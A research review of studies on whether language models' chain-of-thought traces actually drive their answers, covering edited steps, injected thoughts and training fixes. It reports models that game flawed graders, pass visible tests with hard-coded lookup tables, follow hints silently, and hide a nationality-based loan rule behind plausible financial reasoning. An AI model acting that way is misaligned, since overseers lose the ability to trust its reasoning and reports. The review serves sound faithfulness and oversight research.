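*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* examines what models write after an edit. The researchers started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They edited one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

In one example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The edit changes the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12. A model can respond in three ways:

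- **Bypass:** it continues with "So she has 8 apples total" and never mentions the 7.
- **Self-correction:** it points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and arrives at 8.
- **Propagation:** it continues with 12 apples.

Propagation is fairly easy to identify because the final answer is wrong. Telling bypass from self-correction depends on whether the model shows that it noticed the error, which is often unclear. In one logic problem, the edited step gave the value of not(True) as True. The model then evaluated "not(True) and False" as "False and False", which is False. The human annotators would call this a bypass, since the model never addressed the edited step. The language model that sorted the responses was instructed to count such silent use of the right value as a correction. The final answer doesn't help classify the response, because the wrong value would also have given False.

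The researchers sorted about 15,000 correct continuations using four versions of the instructions, and the share labeled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed 97% of the time. But of the 119 in that sample that the study had labeled as self-correction, they labeled 86 as bypass.

"Bypass" in this study therefore includes both a model that ignores the step and answers from the question, and one that checks the apples, finds the mistake and uses the right number without saying so. The researchers also tried to detect bypass from the model's internal values. Their detector matched human labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "bypass".

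### Easy problems and hard ones

The main model in the study was Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model with 9 billion parameters. It responded very differently on three collections of questions:

| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
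| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed the damaged step more often on tasks where it was already less accurate. The same was true within MMLU, where propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The human labels support the order of the three collections but suggest a smaller rise in propagation across them. In a small random sample, the annotators found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels.

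The operator swaps on GSM8K are the closest match to the sign-token rule. Gemma bypassed 95.5% of them, corrected 1.9% and followed 2.6%, compared with following 8.6% of the changed numbers. As in the Jessie problem, several rules fit this pattern, including ignoring signs and answering from the question.

Gemma seems to ignore damaged arithmetic mostly when it can easily get the answer another way. When the researchers made numerical edits to harder, multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, propagation rose to 64.5%, which is evidence against a fixed habit of ignoring edited signs and numbers. Raising a number by one led to about as many wrong answers as more than doubling it.

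The researchers attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of edit. The pooled 0.8% hides a large difference in multistep arithmetic, where edits to the wording propagated 18.6% of the time and numerical edits 64.5%. The 98.8% may also overstate the effect of difficulty, because the researchers define difficulty by the model's own accuracy, and a model that can barely solve a problem might fail after a harmless rewording too. Some of the wrong answers on hard tasks may therefore have little to do with the error in the edited step.

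They also tested the reasoning model from the "not" experiment. It followed the damaged step in only 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, which they credit to a self-checking habit learned through reinforcement learning. But they edited only the numbered steps that the model writes after its long private reasoning. If the private reasoning was still in the input, the model could take the correct result from there.

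### Damage inside the reasoning itself

A fairer test is to damage the long reasoning directly, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 math problems that all nine had solved, as well as smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made a change there and let the model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

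Some changes to the trace introduced a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated piece of reasoning. Others added random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Two changes were harmless: a correct step written by another model and a paraphrase of the trace so far. Most of the models recovered almost every time. The smallest model did worst, and early damage did more harm than late damage. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports a similar pattern, in which propagation fell from 33.5% for early edits to 22.5% for late ones.

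The models often recovered by openly questioning the inserted text. In one problem about a two-digit number, von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces express doubt. This share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

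The length of the traces is further evidence of repair. After a false fact, eight of the nine models wrote traces that were 11% to 66% longer than the originals, not counting the inserted text. After a correct step from another model, the change for these eight was between almost nothing and 14%. A model that just discounted the false fact would have no need for the extra text. (The ninth model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much after either change, so its figures don't help here.)

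Some of the doubt seems to be a reaction to unfamiliar writing, though. In one case, a model responded to a correct step from another model with "Wait, actually, that's correct". It noticed the insertion first and then checked whether the content was true. This is better than detecting an edit and abandoning the answer, which the CSR loss can reward. But a "wait" after an edit doesn't prove that the model found an error.

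On the logic problems, Von Recum and colleagues also added "Wait" themselves after each change. After an early unrelated opening, this raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points. After an early wrong step or false fact, it raised the share by only about one point, perhaps because the models already recovered from most of those errors.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in under 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 of the paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the content was the same. So surface wording affects how carefully these models check their work.

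This makes paraphrasing, which Lanham et al. and Akter et al. used as a control, less reliable for reasoning models. If the answer changes after a paraphrase, it may be only because the new style made the model less likely to check the trace.

The high recovery rates also depend on the choice of problems, which all nine models could already solve. The results for Gemma suggest that models follow errors more often near the limit of their ability. When von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's damaged trace, QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when continuing a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, while the small model recovered on only 67% when continuing QwQ-32B's. The continuing model's ability seems to matter much more than the quality of the reasoning it is given. A strong model might be repairing the damaged step or solving the problem again from the question.

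### Errors in a supplied solution

Models can also receive a damaged solution that they didn't write. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked them to complete it. They compared accuracy after a correct beginning with accuracy after each of five changes. Here are the differences in percentage points, with four of the models as examples:

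| Change to the solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | −18.0 | −58 | −25 | −7 | +1 |
| Result in different units | −8.6 | −33 | −20 | −8 | −2 |
| Wrong equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | −0.4 | −6 | −4 | 0 | +1 |

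The models responded to the wrong results in all three ways seen in the apple example. GPT-4o-mini received "42 + 14 = 54", halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash labeled "40 − 7 = 89" a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then also used 33 without identifying the error.

A wrong equation did much less harm when the solution also kept the correct one. In the third row, the solution might calculate 14 − 12 = 2 and then add that the problem's author thinks 14 − 12 = 4. Even Ministral 3B, the weakest model here, lost only 7 points, compared with 58 when the wrong result replaced the right one. Attributing the wrong equation to the author may have made it less convincing, but the difference also fits the idea that repetition protects a trace.

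The results for units are harder to interpret. A model that answers 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes has the right amount of time, and some questions didn't specify a unit. In their abstract, Aravindan and Kejriwal report a loss of 20% to 30% even for the largest models, but no large model in their table lost more than 8 points.

Larger models were generally more resistant to wrong results. They also tend to be newer and have different training, and Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of size and training.

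### Does reinforcement learning make the steps matter?

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes a stronger claim about training. The study covers 16 models on GSM8K and on SST-2, a task that asks whether a piece of text is positive or negative. To test whether a step is necessary, the researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time. To test whether it is sufficient, they presented each sentence alone. They then combined the two results:

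$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

A trace scores high if the model needs each step but can't get the answer from any one step alone. For example, a necessity of 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.8 give a score of 0.03.

General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, had a necessity below 18% and scored at most 0.03. Models that the researchers class as trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning scored above 0.2. Grok-4 scored low in its reasoning mode, which they class as writing thinking tokens without such training. They conclude that the training explains the higher scores, and that writing out thoughts is not enough to produce them.

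The difference in scores is large but weak evidence about the cause, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and length of reasoning. The label for Grok-4 is also doubtful, since xAI promoted the model at its 2025 launch as a product of very large-scale reinforcement learning. General-purpose models usually go through reinforcement learning too, on human preferences, so at best the study compares different kinds of reward.

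Removing a sentence also doesn't show whether the model never used that step or can easily replace it. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost only one point when steps were missing in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, but it may well have relied on those steps when they were present and worked them out again when they weren't. A capable model will therefore tend to score low on necessity on easy word problems, however it normally reaches its answers.

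For the same reason, it is surprising that some reasoning models have high necessity on such problems. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models recovered from nearly every kind of damage. Both results could hold if a model can fill a gap in its trace while it keeps writing, but not when it has to answer at once. High necessity would then measure how much a model depends on an intact trace when it answers.

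Some comparisons are less favorable to the claim. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the causal effect of each step on the answer in several families of open reasoning models. About 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces had almost no effect, and the share was generally higher in smaller models. The steps with almost no effect sometimes included ones that appear to check earlier work. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't make every step matter, although these results don't rule out an improvement over ordinary models.

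Von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Their models included a more closely matched pair, a thinking and an ordinary version of Qwen3-30B. On word sorting, the thinking version found 50.8% of the mistakes and the ordinary version 2.8%. On logical deduction, the figures were 76.8% and 57.2%. But on multistep arithmetic they were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.0%. Reasoning training may therefore help a model find some errors without making it better at finding a wrong sign or sum.

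The kind of reward used in training probably affects how often models check their work. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them as a stand-in for a human rater. On math problems, it preferred the answer without backtracking 78% of the time under standard instructions and 94% under shorter ones. On the other reasoning problems, the figures were 52% and 70%. Training on such preferences would discourage checking, while a reward for correct answers would at least not discourage it. However, they didn't train a model on these preferences to see whether it stopped checking.

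To show that the objective is the cause, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on the same problems with different rewards, then damage their traces in the same way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* compares Gemma before and after it learned to follow instructions, in a simpler attempt to isolate the effect of training. The attempt failed because the earlier version rarely wrote its reasoning in separate steps that the researchers could edit.

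### When models follow inserted thoughts

Reasoning models don't always recover from inserted text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used a method called Thought Injection to place new reasoning directly into models' traces. This changed the models' outputs, so they were not ignoring their traces altogether.

This is compatible with the high recovery rates, because a false statement can be easier to check than a hint. The model can compare a false statement about a two-digit number with the problem, which is still in the input. A hint towards a particular answer may not conflict with anything, especially if the model was undecided, in which case the model would have no error to find and following the hint would be a normal use of its trace. The recovery experiments also kept only problems that the models could solve, which excludes most of the cases where a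 hint would have the most influence.

The researchers then asked the models to explain their changed outputs. In over 90% of the cases with extreme hints, the models didn't acknowledge the injected reasoning. This is a problem for any test that relies on what a model writes about an edit, because a model that never mentions the inserted text may have ignored it, silently corrected it or followed it. For example, if a hint points to an answer that the model would have given anyway, the answer stays the same. If the model also doesn't mention the hint, the continuation looks like a bypass even if the model relied on the hint completely.

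## Reinforcement learning when the prompt or the grader offers an easier route

The models in the Thought Injection experiments followed hints without acknowledging them, but nobody had trained them to do so. Reinforcement learning can teach this behavior if something in the prompt reliably predicts the rewarded answer. A grader that accepts certain wrong answers can have a similar effect.

Most of the studies below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program scores them. Training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the prompt includes someone's guess, which is right 75% of the time, and the model can solve 40% of the problems itself. Responses that follow the guess score 0.75 on average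 and responses that ignore it score 0.40, so training favors following it.

The reward applies to the whole response, so if two responses both follow a correct guess, training strengthens them equally, even if only one mentions the guess in its trace. If none of the responses mentions the guess, training can't reinforce mentioning it.

### Loan decisions based on nationality

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on what a model writes after it learns a simple rule this way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer. Each prompt described an applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, and the model had to write its reasoning and then recommend "approve" or "reject". In the main experiment, the reward counted "approve" as correct for every Canadian and "reject" for every American. The model could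 earn up to 2 points for the correct recommendation and up to 1 point for formatting and giving a valid answer, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps, and its recommendations then matched nationality for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. But it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, usually in an opening summary of the applicant, compared with 42.8% before training.

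The traces changed less obviously. One 65-year-old applicant earned $63,265 and spent $64,355 a year. When the prompt described him as Canadian, the model wrote that the deficit was a minor concern and approved the loan. When the prompt described him as American and was otherwise identical, the model wrote that the deficit could mean financial strain and rejected him. Each trace is plausible by itself, so a reader would have to compare many applicants to find the rule.

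The researchers then tried rules based on other attributes, and the model learned nearly all of them. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each trace used the attribute to justify the recommendation. For most attributes, the traces seldom did, before or after training. After training, the model used an attribute in its traces slightly more often if doing so had tended to go with correct answers before training, and slightly less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the model already writes.

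Net income was the exception because the model often cited it in its traces, but these traces were still misleading. When the rule was to approve people who spent more than they earned, the model called a $90 surplus too small to support more debt and a $940 deficit insignificant. The judge counted this as using net income, although a reader couldn't tell from any single trace that the model preferred deficits.

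The researchers used an ordinary chat model, which may have already learned to avoid citing nationality or gender. The task also needs no reasoning. A rule that takes several steps to apply might appear in the trace more often, because the model would have to work through the steps somewhere.

### What half a trace still carries

The model could have been taking nationality straight from the prompt and ignoring the trace. To test this, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and kept the trace the same. About 85% of the recommendations didn't change, so the model mostly followed the trace instead of the prompt.

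One reader pointed out in the comments that this figure is less impressive than it seems, because many traces end with a verdict such as "likely to repay the loan on time". A model that copies the verdict would keep its recommendation, much as Liu's models copied the last number.

One of the researchers reported two further checks in the same discussion. In the first, the model could add to the original trace before answering. In the second, the researcher deleted the second half of each trace, leaving about 150 tokens, and the model wrote the rest with the new nationality in the prompt.

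| What the model kept from the original trace | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| All of it, with no further reasoning | about 85% |
| All of it, with further reasoning allowed | 75% |
| The first half | about 37% |

The last row is the most informative because the deletion usually removes the verdict. If only the prompt mattered, fewer than 1% of recommendations would stay the same, since the trained model follows nationality 99.5% of the time. About 37% stayed the same, so the first half of the trace must have outweighed nationality in those cases. Its remarks about the applicant's finances apparently influenced the decision.

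In the other 63% of cases, the model wrote a new second half under the new nationality, and it may have argued there for the opposite recommendation. These cases therefore don't show that the model went straight from the prompt to the recommendation.

The commenter who suggested swapping traces during training had a different objection, arguing that the model decides from nationality before it writes anything. The trace is then a "cache", a convenient record of the decision that the model reads back at the end. The commenter expected the model to depend less on the trace with longer training or noisier traces, because the nationality in the prompt is more reliable. The researcher agreed that the trace works as a cache, but noted that the model didn't have to learn to use it.

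Both accounts fit the 37%, and in both the model reaches its decision through the trace, but the trace doesn't disclose the reason for it. In a test that edits the trace, this model could appear to depend on its reasoning. In a sense it does, but nationality determines which decision the reasoning favors.

### Answers that settle too early

If a model has already decided, it might be possible to detect this before it finishes writing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested this idea on math and code problems in three settings:

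- **Explicit hint:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the correct one. This setting involves no extra training.
- **Implicit hint:** the researchers train the model by reinforcement learning on math problems whose question number is also the answer. For code, the solution appears at the start of the prompt without explanation.
- **Reward bias:** the prompt is normal, but during training the grader also accepts any math answer divisible by 5, or any code answer containing a "2".

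They call a response a shortcut sample if its answer passes only while the hint or flaw is present. They test this by removing the hint and running the model again or, if the grader was flawed, by checking the same answer with a correct grader.

This definition is practical, but it misclassifies some responses. A response that copies the hint counts as faithful if the model also gets the problem right without the hint. With the flawed grader, an honest mistake counts as a shortcut if the wrong answer happens to be divisible by 5.

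One of their examples is also ambiguous. The problem asks for the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. After training with the biased grader, the model correctly found that the two contributions were 1 and 15, wrote that adding them gives the constant term, and then answered 15 instead of 16. That answer earns the reward because it is a multiple of 5. But the model seems to have taken 15 from its trace and skipped the final addition, rather than bypassing the trace completely.

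To measure early commitment, Zhang and colleagues cut the trace after each step and add text that makes the model answer immediately. They then look at its probabilities for the first token of the answer and calculate

$$C = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

*C* is the entropy of the distribution with its sign reversed, so a higher value means more certainty. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, *C* is about −0.33. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is about −2.30. The method plots *C* against progress through the trace and takes the area under the curve. A model that is certain from the start has a larger area than one that becomes certain gradually. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

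The table shows how well this separates shortcut samples from faithful ones for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each number is the probability that a random shortcut sample scores higher than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. TRACE is an earlier method that draws eight samples instead of reading the probabilities directly.

| Setting | Early commitment, math | TRACE, math | Early commitment, code | TRACE, code |
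|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.637 | 0.601 |
| Implicit hint | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.774 | 0.708 |
| Reward bias | 0.928 | 0.941 | 0.773 | 0.759 |

Another table in the paper gives 0.904 instead of 0.928. Early commitment is about as accurate as TRACE on math, slightly more accurate on code, and 11 to 18 times faster. Detection was harder early in training, when the model had only begun to exploit the hint.

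Asking the model about its own confidence worked badly. In most settings, it reported less confidence when it was taking a shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the responses and flag shortcuts, and it did worse overall. The comparison seems unfair because the prompt printed in the paper has a place for the response but not the question, so GPT-4o apparently couldn't see the hint. On math, its F1 scores, which combine the share of shortcuts it found with the share of its flags that were right, were 0.59 to 0.66. Flagging every response would score 0.67 if half of them used shortcuts.

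A model may also be certain early because the question is easy. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the model's answer to school science questions was usually fixed before it wrote a trace. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging math problems, which probably avoided many such false alarms, but a detector in normal use would also be run on easy questions. Because the method uses only the first token, a model split between 30 and 32 may look certain, since both start with 3. Ye and colleagues' measure has the same weakness.

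They also used the detector to attach a warning to suspicious responses before a reward model scored them. This made the reward model's choices about 8% more faithful by their measure. They did not train a model on those scores. A model trained that way could learn an easy rule, which is to keep the probabilities spread out until the last step, whatever it had already decided. They did not test for this.

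### Limiting the direct route from prompt to answer

Another approach is to change the training so that the model has less opportunity to learn the direct route. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from three properties that a faithful trace should have. Write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer, so the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
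- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the trace. For the other two properties, they calculate how sensitive the answer's loss is to a small change in each token's internal representation. Let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the sums of these sensitivities over the tokens of the prompt, the trace and the answer. The prompt's share is

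$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

A second measure, Grad-Nec, is the trace's share of the same total. A faithful trace should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec.

They checked these measures on two models, using only questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, while a measure of necessity based on KL divergence ranked the models in the opposite order. But with only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The two gradient measures also aren't independent, since a smaller share for the prompt usually means a larger share for the trace.

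Jia and colleagues then changed how GRPO updates the model, leaving the responses and rewards as they were. They tried four versions:

- **Update mask:** when the training program recalculates the loss, the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, which means they can't read from it directly.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer tokens can read the prompt, but training can't strengthen that connection.
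- **CoT Gradient:** all tokens take part in the calculation, but only those in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- **FACT:** training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, and the model has to do well despite this. (The method is unrelated to FACT-E.)

In their first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, overall accuracy leveled off near 75%. The model followed wrong guesses increasingly often, and its traces rarely included the guess. All four changes made the guess appear in the trace much more often. CoT Gradient also gave substantially higher accuracy when the guess was wrong.

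A model could score well on all three properties without doing any arithmetic if it copied the professor's number into its trace and then from the trace into its answer. The trace would determine the answer, the prompt would add nothing further, and changing the number in the trace would change the answer. The higher accuracy when the professor's guess is wrong is evidence that CoT Gradient taught more than this rule.

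Jia and colleagues tested directly for a different cheap rule, which is to mention the guess but not use the mention. They changed the guess in the prompt or in the trace by reversing its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number. For each change, they measured the KL divergence between the answers before and after, then compared the two:

$$\frac{K_{\text{trace}} - K_{\text{prompt}}}{K_{\text{trace}} + K_{\text{prompt}}}$$

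If a change in the trace shifts the answer by 3 nats and the same change in the prompt shifts it by 1, the score is 0.5. With ordinary GRPO, the score became increasingly negative during training, so the guess in the prompt affected the answer more than its copy in the trace did. With the update mask, gradient mask and CoT Gradient, the score stayed near or above zero. It would have been clearly negative if the model had learned to mention the guess in the trace without using it. But a score near zero means the guess in the prompt matters about as much as its copy in the trace.

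In the next experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended on tests they could see. They learned to pass those tests without fixing the program, by writing a lookup table that lists the correct output for each visible input. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Ordinary GRPO and the gradient mask almost never produced traces that revealed the table. The other three changes produced such traces much more often, and CoT Gradient was the most consistent.

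In the printed examples, the traces that reveal the lookup table list ordinary problems, such as empty input, and then present the table as a "corrected version". The model drafts its answer in the trace without explaining that it means to cheat, and a model that had only learned to write its answer twice would score well on the pattern-matching measure. The draft is still useful to someone reading the trace, and a language model acting as judge largely agreed that these traces revealed the trick. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their methods make shortcuts more visible but don't always remove them.

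In the last experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on math without hints and then tested with wrong ones. CoT Gradient didn't reduce how often the model followed the hints, but it kept "implicit" mentions of them in about 90% of the traces that led to a hinted answer. Under ordinary GRPO, these mentions became rarer. In the arithmetic experiment, a mention counts as implicit if the hinted number appears anywhere in the trace. If the same definition applies here, any of these traces that states its final answer will count, because that answer is the hinted number. The rate of explicit mentions is better evidence, and it stayed stable under CoT Gradient but fell under ordinary GRPO.

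The loan model shows why these properties don't guarantee disclosure. Its traces often determined the recommendation, and the prompt added fairly little beyond the trace, so the model came close to satisfying sufficiency and completeness. Deleting half the trace also changed many recommendations. Yet no trace gave nationality as a reason. To satisfy the three properties, the model only has to base its recommendation on the trace, and it can do that with a trace that describes the applicant's finances in a biased way.

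### Reducing the influence of shortcut examples

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to identify which training examples teach a shortcut. Their method, Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), uses supervised training, but the idea could also apply to reinforcement learning. The method needs a small validation set in which the shortcut doesn't work.

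For each training example, SART calculates how the example would change the model's weights. It then measures two things. The alignment $A$ is the cosine similarity between this change and the one that would most improve performance on the validation set. The concentration $R$ is the share of the gradient that comes from the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens. With the chosen settings, the shortcut score and the example's weight in training are

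$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

For example, if $A$ is −0.1 and $R$ is 0.7, $S$ is 0.6 and the example gets about 17% of its normal weight. SART also modifies the gradients of suspicious examples (gradient surgery) by removing the part that lies along the validation gradient and halving the part that comes from the answer tokens.

Cao and colleagues tested this on three synthetic yes-or-no tasks with a model of just 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model had to say whether *a* + *b* is at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the labels followed a simpler rule, which was whether *a* is at least 5. For 7 + 1, that rule wrongly says yes. Here are the averages over the three tasks:

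| Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Best alternative by accuracy (removing harmful examples) | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART, reduced weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| SART, gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| SART, both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The gain is very large, but the method as printed makes it hard to explain. If an example has an alignment of 0.2, its update would improve validation performance slightly, but the surgery removes the part that helps because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.3. This would happen to many of the non-shortcut examples, since most of them cluster around an alignment of zero in the paper's plot. The results may depend on details of the code that the formula doesn't capture. The search over settings also reports only 87.6% and 74.2% for the same values, and the paper doesn't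 explain the difference.

The tests are a fair check for the shortcut that Cao and colleagues put in the data, but not for a rule that also works on the validation set. SART would treat such a rule as good reasoning. With edited traces, this could easily happen if someone used the same program to edit the training and validation sets. A rule that reacts to out-of-place signs would then improve validation performance, and its gradients would be well aligned.

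The concentration measure has a simpler weakness, since adding reasoning tokens tends to lower the answer's share of the gradient whether or not the model uses those tokens. Cao and colleagues didn't test for this effect. On the arithmetic task, each method they list has the same score for "reasoning" as for accuracy, which suggests the model may not have written any separate reasoning to assess.

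### Rewarding traces that predict behavior

Unlike CSR, which edits the trace, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) changes the question and rewards the trace for helping someone predict what the model would do on the new one. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) mainly used CST to make models report when a cue in the prompt had influenced them.

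In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when her husband said he was saving it for himself. The prompt ends with a cue saying the user thinks the answer is no. The model answers no with the cue and yes without it. A second language model, the simulator, reads the original question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The trace earns a reward if the prediction is right.

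If the trace doesn't lead to a correct prediction, the original model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes good traces more likely and bad ones less likely. In the experiments with cues, Hase and Potts sampled only one trace per question by default, so most of the improvement probably came from the rewriting rather than from exploration by reinforcement learning. A version with eight samples and no rewriting took over ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two.

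Before training, the model noted the user's opinion about the donut but didn't say that it was following that opinion. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that the answer would be yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. CST only rewards the model for making its deference to the user clear in the trace, and doesn't discourage the deference itself.

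For cues, the reported score is the geometric mean of the rate at which the simulator detects real influence and the rate at which it correctly finds none. On four datasets, CST raised this score for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, by 31 to 48 points. On one of them, which tests whether one sentence implies another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

Hase and Potts checked for several cheap rules more carefully than the other studies did:

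| Cheap rule | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always admit to following the cue | False alarms | Below 3% on the sentence task |
| Make the answers easier to predict, not the traces | A simulator that can't see the trace | No clear gain in the cue experiments |
| Learn phrases for the six training cues | Six cues kept out of training | Score of 81% |
| Follow cues more often, so that the admission is true | How often cues change the answer | Roughly constant for large models |

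The reward risked teaching the model to follow cues more often. It gave extra weight to traces that helped when the answer alone did not, which mostly happened when a cue had influenced the model. Hase and Potts found that too high a weight could have this effect, and they chose one that kept the rate of cue-following about the same.

CST worked less well when the change to the question was harder to anticipate. For more general changes, such as asking about a different substance, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better traces. Another experiment added the cue to the second question, so the model had to say in advance how a cue would affect it, and it ended up guessing which of the six cues to discuss.

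The method also largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as "INCORRECT". When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B, a larger model, on such cues, its score rose only from 53% to 57%, versus 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer. The model fit the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts connect the failure to earlier findings that language models handle negation badly. A simple rule could also explain the success with favorable cues. Each question had only two options, so the model could compare its answer with the option named in the cue and report influence more often when they matched. This rule would fail when the cue argues against an option, because a match then means the model chose the option the cue opposed. Hase and Potts didn't test for this rule, and it wouldn't explain why training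 directly on opposing cues failed too.

Having only two options also limits how much the trace has to explain. If the trace says that a cue changed the answer, the simulator can infer that the model would otherwise have given the other one. One accurate sentence is therefore enough, and the remaining steps can be irrelevant. Hase and Potts didn't edit the traces to see whether the answers depended on them. A model could choose its answer directly from the prompt, accurately report that the cue changed its answer, and still earn the full reward.
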